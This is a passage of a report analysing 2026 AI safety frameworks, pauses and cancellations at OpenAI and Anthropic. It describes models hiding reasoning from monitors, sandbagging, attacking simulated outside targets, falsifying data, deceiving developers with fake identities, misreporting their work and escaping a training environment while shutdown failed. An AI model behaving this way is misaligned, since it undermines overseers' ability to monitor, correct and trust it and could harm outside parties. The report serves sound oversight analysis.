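This doesn't cast doubt on the Critical rating, since there is no higher level that the model could have hidden. It matters more for OpenAI's finding that Astra falls below High in AI self-improvement, which depends on the model having done its best on the tests. OpenAI had told the model to cheat in these experiments, so they are evidence of an ability but little evidence of whether Astra would use it unprompted. But when OpenAI merely mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, and did not ask it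 to hide anything, Astra wrote less and the monitor caught it less often.

Monitors that also see a model's actions do much better. When OpenAI ordered Astra to attack the decoys, these monitors caught every attack. OpenAI's system for released models uses both kinds of information. Serious attacks tend to be visible in a model's actions, but quieter sabotage is the greater worry because it can look like an honest mistake. In some tests, Astra completed sabotage tasks of this kind without setting off the most urgent alarm.

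The April text covers this situation. For a High or Critical model that is able and inclined to undermine its safeguards, it lists as a potential response that the case for those safeguards should still hold. OpenAI argues that its case does, because it relies mainly on Astra's better behaviour and treats monitoring as a second layer. The company says it will not accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it has not published the limit.

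### What the UK institute found

Outside tests of a model's behaviour are especially important if good behaviour is the main safeguard. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had also tested ChatGPT agent, placed Astra in simulations of difficult hacking tests where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated outside targets, including attempts to slip malicious code into software that other people maintain. When the institute changed the instructions to rule out internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

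Nobody was harmed, because every target was simulated. Astra often noticed this, and the results are much less alarming if it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real. The institute was still investigating whether that was the case when OpenAI released the model. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that Robert Kirk, the institute's lead researcher on these tests, later called the results concerning anyway, because Astra also attacked targets that it had described as real.

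These findings seem to conflict with OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model to date. On 28 September the institute reported that Astra made such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. Both sets of tests could be accurate, because OpenAI's decoy test closely resembled the July breach, while the institute's simulations involved a different temptation and vaguer rules. Astra may have learned to avoid the kind of target involved in the July breach without learning to stay within its task more generally. The fall from 12% to 0.4% suggests that it obeys a clear prohibition nearly every time. But customers will not foresee every prohibition they need, and OpenAI plans to let agents like Astra work for long periods with little supervision.

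In a smaller test by Apollo Research, a company that looks for deception in AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at the highest setting, Astra's reasoning showed about half the time that it knew it was being tested, a weakness this test shares with many of OpenAI's. Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence either way.

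OpenAI knew about the 60 attacks before the release and published them in the system card. Its leaders still judged the safeguards sufficient, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The framework does not specify how many unauthorised attacks in a simulation would be too many.

### A costly delay, or 27 days?

On a favourable reading, this is the best example so far of a framework requiring a real sacrifice from a company. OpenAI had a valuable model nearly ready when its tests suggested that the model was Critical, and it said so within a day of reaching that conclusion. It then stopped a significant part of its own work, spent heavily on monitoring and sold the model to most customers without its most advanced cyber abilities. It did this under a written rule that predated the test results by more than a year. In the 2025 cases, no framework is known to have interrupted a company's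 research in this way.

A less favourable reading is that the strictest rule in the framework failed in 27 days. OpenAI had promised to halt at Critical but did not fully do so. It began selling the model two days after rating it at the highest level of danger. It decided for itself that the new safeguards were sufficient, while its own tests were finding that one of them worked less well on this model than on the last.

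The unfavourable reading is right about the halt but less fair about the length of the delay, because OpenAI's framework commits it to adequate safeguards, not to a long wait. A company that builds good safeguards in four weeks has met that commitment as well as one that takes a year. OpenAI also had a respectable reason to hurry. It expected other developers, including some that publish their models for anyone to download, to reach similar abilities soon, and defenders would need good tools by then. But this is a better argument for giving Astra to vetted defenders quickly than for selling it to everyone at the same time.

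The better objection to the speed is that outsiders had too little time to check the safeguards. Apollo had three days. The UK institute had to leave out its tests of whether people could monitor Astra while it worked as an agent, which was the main open question about the model. The institute's comparison of Astra with earlier OpenAI models appeared 25 days after the release. Waiting a few more weeks would have answered some of these questions before customers had the model. The framework allowed OpenAI to release the model without the answers, because it calls for outside testing only when the company thinks a model warrants it and testers are available.

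Outsiders can confirm the Critical rating, the release date and the limits on access. They also know far more about the breach than OpenAI alone had told them, because the company gave Redwood and METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they have only OpenAI's word for the slowdown. No independent group has published a record of which training runs stopped, when, or what OpenAI would otherwise have done with them. Later in September, OpenAI halted training again and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the model's planned successor, because of its behaviour in alignment tests. This makes it harder to believe that the August pause was only for show.

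## Has any developer cancelled a release or stopped training for safety reasons?

For safety reasons, OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training for weeks at a time during 2026. A capability threshold contributed to OpenAI's August slowdown, but the companies' leaders made most of the other decisions at their own discretion.

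### Delays before 2026

Companies were withholding models before anyone had written a safety framework. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, but published only a version less than a tenth of the size. It worried that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no written rule for deciding when the model was safe enough to publish, and it lost little by waiting because it had no product to sell. Some researchers accused it of seeking attention, and companies have faced the same accusation over such announcements ever since.

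In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of an OpenAI model that anyone would be able to download and run. Samaa TV quotes him as saying that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and that once the weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". This is a good reason for extra care, since a company can patch or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. But it was the second delay within weeks, and Altman had attributed the first to an unexpected advance in research. OpenAI released the model in early August, so the safety tests delayed it by about three weeks at most.

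Many delays don't count because they had nothing to do with safety. Google put off launch events for its first Gemini model in late 2023, reportedly because the model handled some non-English questions badly. Meta postponed Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model, in 2025 after engineers struggled to improve it enough, according to the Wall Street Journal. xAI released Grok 3 about two months after the date Elon Musk had given, while still expanding the data centre it used for training.

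### GPT-6.1 Astra

The safety decisions of 2026 differed a good deal in what they stopped.

| Decision | What stopped | For how long | What went on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's summer pause | Some training of unreleased models and some hacking tests | Several weeks | Sale of existing models |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | At most 33 days | ChatGPT and the service for developers |
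| OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | One release, planned for October | For good | Sale of GPT-6 Astra and work on later versions |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay | The first large stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Sale of existing models and other research |

Of the four cases, GPT-6.1 Astra is the only one in which a company gave up a product it had planned to sell. The model was meant to follow GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical, and to do harder tasks with less human help. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped it, and OpenAI confirmed the decision to Reuters. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in testing the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own work inaccurately. OpenAI's head of safety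 systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and on telling users what it had done.

These two faults are much worse together. If an agent oversteps its instructions and reports this honestly, its user can undo the damage and give it clearer instructions, but if it also misreports its work, the user may not find out until something breaks. OpenAI meant to sell this model for work with less supervision, so users would have had fewer chances to notice.

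Jackson reports that OpenAI planned to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, which is the model that pre-training produces before later stages shape its behaviour. OpenAI therefore lost a launch and some of the later training, but kept the results of pre-training, the first and largest stage.

OpenAI also kept selling GPT-6 Astra, which had also gone beyond its task in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute. In those simulations, according to Jackson, the model created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. OpenAI may well have been right that the newer model was worse, but customers can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the tests its successor failed.

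No threshold in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers honesty or staying within a task. The framework was still relevant to the decision, because OpenAI had justified releasing GPT-6 Astra mainly by its good behaviour. The case for releasing a successor that could hack at least as well and behaved worse would have been weaker, and the advisory group might have found its safeguards insufficient. Jain, however, spoke of a general safety bar for anything OpenAI releases to users. The cancellation looks like a choice by OpenAI's leaders that the framework would have supported and might have required.

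Outsiders can confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra did not go on sale in October, but they have to rely on OpenAI for the reason. A disappointing model would also have been easier to cancel, so weak performance may have contributed to the decision. Jain said the model had improved in some ways, which counts slightly against this explanation, but she did not say by how much.

### Two pauses after agents misbehaved

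Anthropic disclosed on 1 September that it had paused some training over the summer. Fortune (2026) reports that the pause covered unreleased models and lasted several weeks. The pause followed incidents Anthropic had reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK institute. Anthropic also stopped outside testers from running hacking tests on its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

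Anthropic's training pause was only partial. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (*Beijing Business Today*) reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic stopped non-essential training, froze the set-up of some of its reinforcement learning, and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability. The reassignment cost Anthropic money, since those engineers would otherwise have been building products to sell.

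Outsiders could not have detected this pause while it was happening. In mid-August, Anthropic had said its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The pause is compatible with that statement, because a company can stop some training after an incident without thinking the models themselves require it. But anyone who relied on the statement would have thought Anthropic was carrying on while OpenAI slowed down. The RSP did not clearly require the pause, because it has no threshold for cyberattacks and its promises to delay development concern automated research.

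OpenAI's September training pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an internal research model reached an outside service from an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep closed. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes those earlier cases as background to the pause. OpenAI's own incident report links the pause to the 20 September incident, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

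The incident also tested OpenAI's new monitoring, just after the company had spent two months improving its controls. An alert came within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, well past OpenAI's target for its most serious alerts.

OpenAI considered the incident less severe than earlier ones but still stopped training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. In early July, its staff had restarted tests after agents crashed an internal service. The company had evidently become less willing to continue after a warning, though by September it was also under pressure from lawmakers and the press.

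OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes stronger barriers and offline environments for training and testing. The company had used its strongest models to search for ways through the barriers. This is sensible because such models find flaws that people miss, but it depends on the models reporting everything they find, and tests had shown that Astra could secretly underperform when told to. By then, OpenAI had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The pause lasted at most 33 days, counting from the incident to the 23 October announcement.

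Customers noticed nothing because ChatGPT and the service for developers kept running, but the pause set back research. OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the incident happened and planned to start a new one with more work on alignment, so it lost at least some of the computing it had already done. Its researchers also couldn't use their best agents for a time. If the suspended models did much of the work that OpenAI credits to its agents, the pause would have slowed many projects unrelated to the incident.

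The framework partly supports this pause. It requires adequate safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, and a failed shutdown is good evidence that safeguards are inadequate. If the research model was as capable as Astra, OpenAI could hardly have continued without breaking that rule. But the company set its own terms for restarting, without needing anyone outside to agree. It told the Associated Press that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

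### Anthropic's next model

Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training its next model is different because no incident prompted it. Amodei said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Acting before anything goes wrong is what the frameworks' designers hoped companies would do. But such a decision is also harder to check, because there is no incident report to compare it with.

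Delaying pre-training makes sense if the worry is theft, because a finished run produces new weights that are more valuable to steal. Alignment work depends less on when pre-training happens, since much of it is done in later training, but a company that understands its current models better may also make better choices when it starts training the next one.

Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models) to work such as alignment. The delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that other research can also continue. The company can keep improving its current models with reinforcement learning, and it can use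 the chips it had set aside for pre-training to serve customers or run experiments.

Most of the cost will therefore come later. If the next model goes on sale six weeks later than it would have, Anthropic loses six weeks of the extra revenue the new model would have earned over the old one, plus any customers who leave for a competitor in the meantime. It may lose less if the transferred staff find ways to speed up the later stages, or much more if a competitor launches a better model during those weeks. Nobody can calculate the loss yet, because the model doesn't exist.

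Amodei called the delay voluntary, and none of the RSP's thresholds is known to have required it. He rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not say what evidence would convince him of that, so it is hard to see how anyone could hold Anthropic to the statement.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). If a company needed 12 weeks to build each model with the help of the last one, adding a full two weeks each time would reduce its output from about 4.3 models a year to about 3.7. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the company can keep using the older model during the wait.

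The wait is more useful for testing than for slowing developers down. Two weeks may be enough to discover that a model attacks outside targets when it gets stuck, but they are less likely to reveal rare or delayed misbehaviour, and some failures appear only when people use the model. In July 2026, OpenAI found that a model it had trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways its tests had not caught, and it paused access to the model, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

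### Why an unreleased model can still do harm

Keeping a model from the public greatly reduces the danger that someone will misuse it. A criminal outside the company can't ask the model for help with a weapon if only the developer's staff can use it. A few thousand employees, whom the company knows and can monitor, are a much smaller risk than hundreds of millions of strangers.

Withholding a release does much less to prevent loss of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an internal test, and OpenAI says a research model it used only internally was the main cause. A model needs only tools and a weak barrier to reach the outside world, and developers routinely give their models tools. Internal models may also behave worse than released ones because, as OpenAI notes, models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training.

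A model that stays inside a company can also be stolen, and it can speed up the development of its successors. A company that decides not to sell its best model may use it more heavily for research, because it has chips to spare. The company's capabilities might then advance further beyond what outsiders know about. An unreleased model also misses the scrutiny of customers and independent researchers, who find many of the faults in released models.

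Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. She had spoken to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They described models far more capable than any on sale and said the companies had struggled to contain or control them even in their own tests.

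*Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the Axios report, says staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited access, or stop training more powerful models. Internal use would leave the risks of theft, escape and runaway research in place. Narrower products would bring in some money and outside scrutiny, but the full model would still be running inside the company. Stopping training would at least keep the danger from growing, though companies would still need to guard their existing models.

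OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic agreed that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it might slow down or hold back, Mills reports. Neither company denied the main claim or committed to anything by a specific date. The sources were anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small share of two large workforces. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable. Still, the report is consistent with what the companies had already disclosed about their agents, and two dozen people are too many to dismiss as a few disgruntled colleagues.

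Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks both have some rules for using models internally, and OpenAI now has an alignment test that can block internal use of Astra and similar models. But Anthropic has 30 days to report on a riskier internal model, so the public could learn of the danger up to a month after the company did, while the model might still be in use.

### Are the announcements publicity?

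Some critics think that companies announce pauses mainly to look responsible or to make their products sound powerful. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Anthropic's calls for a pause are part of a long effort to strengthen its market position with a story about safety. Companies do have an incentive to do this, because many customers want a supplier they can trust, and rules that slow everybody down may suit a company that is already ahead.

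Publicity would explain OpenAI's announcement about GPT-2 fairly well, since the company told the world that its model wrote too convincingly to publish and gave up almost nothing. It is a poor explanation for the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI had to admit that its newest model overstepped its instructions and misdescribed its work, the faults a business would least like to find in an agent. OpenAI made this admission a day before its annual developer conference, where it would naturally have shown a new model.

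There is little direct evidence of cost. Jackson points to users who promised to switch to Anthropic, and to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Promises to switch often come to nothing, and neither sign shows how much revenue OpenAI lost, but both count against the idea that the company expected to profit from the news. According to Fortune, both companies were reportedly preparing at the beginning of September to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, so an announcement that worried investors could have been very expensive.

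The share sales also complicate the argument, because another breach would have frightened investors more than a pause did. The company therefore had a selfish reason to stop training after an incident, and the September pause may have been partly an attempt to avoid worse news coverage. That would make it prudent business rather than a bid for publicity. Abandoning a training run is also a strange way to get attention when a promise to do better would have cost nothing. And TechSpot reports that Altman's public backing for Amodei's call to slow down helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

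Anthropic's pre-training delay is the hardest of these cases to defend against the charge. Amodei announced it in an essay that also argued for new laws, so it served as an example for his own proposals. Anthropic withdrew no product, and the losses from the delay are still to come. But the announcement came 11 days after the company's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion according to Ortutay, so it could neither have helped sell those shares nor put off their buyers. Moving more than 100 specialists away from building the next model is a substantial sacrifice only if they stay on safety work rather than returning in January.

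Anthropic could resolve some of this uncertainty without revealing secrets. Amodei writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. These evaluators could publish the date pre-training starts, the security work Anthropic had finished by then, and how many of the transferred staff were still doing safety work six months later.

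## What happens to a promise when keeping it becomes costly?

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the most demanding promise in its RSP, which was to stop work on a dangerous model if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic had not yet had to stop work under this promise. All three leading developers have revised their frameworks since 2023, sometimes making the rules stricter, but the February revision deserves the closest look because it removed the rule that could have cost Anthropic the most.

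### The pause commitment and its footnote

Anthropic used to call the RSP a "public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund interpret this as implying a pause until the safeguards were ready.

The promise always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic greatly widened the exception, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then also press the US government to regulate.

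From then on, Anthropic could set aside its promise if even one competitor was careless. But this exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct the many people who thought the promise was binding.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0, 24 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping work | "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Delay "as needed" in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
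| Careless competitors | Anthropic starts from strong safeguards and may lower them | Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and may raise them |
| Theft of weights by states | A required standard for the more dangerous models | "security roughly in line with RAND SL4", as a recommendation to the industry |
| Automated research | A threshold at the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher", with a required case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks | A threshold at two years of AI progress in one, with a "strong argument" recommended to the industry |
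| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered |

(RAND's SL4 is a security level meant to stop theft by hostile states.)

Anthropic weakened its promise to build stronger safeguards for later models, but it did not remove any existing protection and still promises to keep its ASL-3 safeguards.

### A roadmap, risk reports and outside reviewers

Anthropic replaced the pause mainly with promises to publish more. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal was to start ambitious projects on protecting model weights. Another is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic writes that these goals are "not hard commitments", and it grades its own progress.

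By 2 April Anthropic (2026) had reported meeting two of the goals by launching the security projects and finishing an internal report on its data retention policies. Goals like these are fairly easy to meet, since the first required only starting the projects and the second only writing a document, though Anthropic then replaced the first with more detailed goals. It also says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. That is a good rule, but it is in tension with a revision that turned requirements into recommendations partly because Anthropic might not have been able to meet them.

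The risk reports are probably more valuable. Williams and Freund point out that no other leading developer explains in a structured way why it decided to go ahead, and the reports also cover some internal models. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if competitors' models make its contribution look small, but it can still release them. Williams and Freund argue that such a report would attract much less attention from the public and governments than a pause.

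Version 3.0 also requires outside review of a risk report, but only if the report both covers a model past the threshold for automated research and leaves out information an outside researcher would need. In February 2026 none of Anthropic's models met that test. A reviewer would see a nearly complete version of the report and have 30 days to publish comments. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review may not have family or romantic ties to anyone there.

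Anthropic still promises to delay in only two cases, when it has a clear lead and when all its competitors have contained the risk. This leaves a large gap. If Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold and a competitor with poor safeguards is two months behind, neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitor hasn't contained the risk. This situation is close to the race that Anthropic gives as its reason for the change.

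The condition about competitors is hard to meet because it covers all of them. If there were four competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of making a convincing case, the chance that all four would succeed would be only about 41% (0.8^4). The promise for when Anthropic is ahead lasts only as long as its lead, which a delay would use up.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is better and that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, but it does not promise to delay a model to do so.

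### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that the danger depends on what all developers do. It said that if it paused development to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

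This is a good argument against a long pause, because a company that stops for a year may end up with no leading model to study and much less money for studying it. The argument is weaker against a short pause. Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some training for weeks in the summer of 2026, and both were still among the leaders in December. The argument also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than whichever developer would overtake it. That may be true, but Anthropic is badly placed to judge, and any developer could claim the same about itself.

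In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for a single company. It quoted RAND's view that SL5, a standard meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But the standard Anthropic turned into a recommendation was roughly SL4, and the difficulty of SL5 does not show that SL4 was out of reach.

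Anthropic also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

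The ambiguity helps to explain why the thresholds did not persuade governments and other companies to act, as Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety. It is less clear why ambiguity should end the pause commitment, because the old RSP already called for stricter safeguards when the company was unsure. Anthropic says it followed that approach and managed the ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". At the next level, acting on a suspicion might have meant stopping for months over a danger that did not exist. By its own account, then, Anthropic withdrew a commitment that it expected to be more disruptive than the one it had kept.

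Williams and Freund also list an incentive problem among the justifications for the change. Crossing a threshold could trigger costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one.

For example, on 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for doing the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. The timing looks bad, although crossing the threshold would have required a written case about misalignment, not a pause, and Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The new version does not remove the incentive, because both promises to delay and the requirement for outside review still depend on Anthropic declaring that a model has crossed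 the remaining threshold for automated research.

### Was it ever a commitment?

Critics argue that if a company drops a promise once it might have to keep it, the promise was never a commitment. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". As The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pause commitment. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

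The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and the statement is about the company as a whole, so the total is poor evidence of how many objected to the February change. The Future of Life Institute had given Anthropic the highest grade of nine developers that summer, but the grade was a C+, so leading that ranking doesn't mean a company is safe.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and offered something else. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment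 the company would not follow. They were also less worried than others because they had never thought a pause likely.

But Anthropic could also have made a smaller promise, such as to pause for six weeks whenever a model crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready. In November 2026 it voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least that long, so it could presumably have kept such a promise. Williams and Freund themselves suggest other undemanding commitments, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the release of especially capable models.

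Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to keep it, so the critics are not quite right about the timing. Withdrawing it openly was also better than breaking it, but this does not fully answer them. The point of promising in advance to pause is to bind the company in case it doesn't want to pause when the time comes, and a promise it withdraws as that time approaches does not bind it.

How much Anthropic gave up in February depends on how strong the promise was by then. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" its biggest change. They also note that others think the old commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. As written in 2023, the promise was strong, with a narrow exception. The October 2024 change in the footnote made it much weaker, because Anthropic could then suspend it if even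 one competitor was careless. That change, sixteen months before the rewrite, may have been the more important one.

### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company may pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This changed very little, since nothing had prevented it from pausing before. In a less visible change, Anthropic dropped version 3.0's requirement that "separate internal reviewers" look for weaknesses in each risk report. The July text requires only internal feedback, which may come from people who worked on the report.

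Version 3.2 was an improvement because it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic must carry out the review if the trust requests one, though it may keep the result private.

In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The old threshold covered a model that could "significantly help" a capable team make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. The new one requires a more capable model, one that can replace expertise that only a small number of people, perhaps hundreds, now have, though the weapon need only be about as damaging as COVID-19. A model that gives substantial help with an extremely destructive weapon but could not replace a leading specialist might have crossed the old threshold and not the new one.

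Version 3.4 also tightens one requirement and loosens another. Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in its public risk reports, but it no longer has to show the unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, only to at least 200 employees. Anthropic reasons, sensibly, that a growing company has to protect sensitive information more carefully. But the change also means that fewer people can notice if the public version leaves out something important.

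### Rules that changed just before they applied

Some of Anthropic's earlier revisions fit the critics' complaint better than the February one. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security part of that standard. The earlier wording excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees who secretly work for a foreign state. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic could now meet the standard without protecting against either group.

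Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from many people using a model without safeguards, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. Few employees could steal the model anyway. The argument has some force, but a single insider who stole and published the weights would let anyone with enough computing power run the model without its filters. The change may have been reasonable, but Anthropic made it just before the old rule would first have applied, which is when outsiders have most reason to be suspicious.

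Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had dropped another promise, to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Under that promise, it would have needed tests for ASL-4 by the time Opus 4 became its first ASL-3 model. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels, and it promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This approach is more flexible but lacks the old deadline.

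Anthropic has also been unusually open about small failures. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days past its three-month limit and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It then extended the limit to six months, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. Careful tests every six months may well be better than rushed ones every three, but the same delay would not have been a failure under the new limit.

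### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's revisions

The competitor clause that OpenAI added to its framework in April 2025 is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exception. It applies only once another developer has released a high-risk system, whereas Anthropic's applied as soon as a competitor was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, but the other developer's may be very weak. If the competitor blocked 60% of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocked 99%, OpenAI could drop to 61% and still meet this requirement. The only other limit would be OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk.

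The same rewrite removed persuasion from the framework. In the 2023 version, a model reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion to other policies, including its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. It said persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive".

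OpenAI has a point about ordinary persuasion, because a model that writes somewhat better political advertisements is a problem for society but is unlikely to kill thousands of people. The critic is right about the old Critical level, since a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could surely help to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI has since partly restored the subject. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 written to meet legal requirements, lists "harmful manipulation" among its risks.

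The April 2025 rewrite also made some rules stricter. The 2023 framework hardly covered misalignment, while the new one requires safeguards against it when OpenAI uses certain models internally. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* doubts that the text is much of a commitment, but calls this part much better than before.

OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework on 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and the first signs that Astra might be Critical. It said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and would bring together its safeguards for training and for released models. The new text does not seem to have appeared by early December. OpenAI rated Astra under the April 2025 version, and its *Safety* page listed no new framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November the company published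 *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it manages risk from training to release. This covers some of the same ground but is not titled as a new version of the framework.

Google DeepMind has also both strengthened and weakened its framework. During 2025 it broadened the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment. But it also dropped the example of a doubling from its threshold for automated research, which left outsiders with no number to check. And it adopted the measure for weapons under which Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold.

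### Stricter, looser or unclear

The table sorts the main revisions by their effect on what a company must do or disclose. A stricter rule is not necessarily a better one.

| Company and date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research | Stricter |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Replaces tests set in advance with a duty to argue that a model is far from a threshold | Unclear: heavier burden of proof, more discretion |
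| Anthropic, October 2024 | Widens the exception for careless competitors | Looser |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Allows six months of improvements between full assessments, up from three | Looser |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Stricter |
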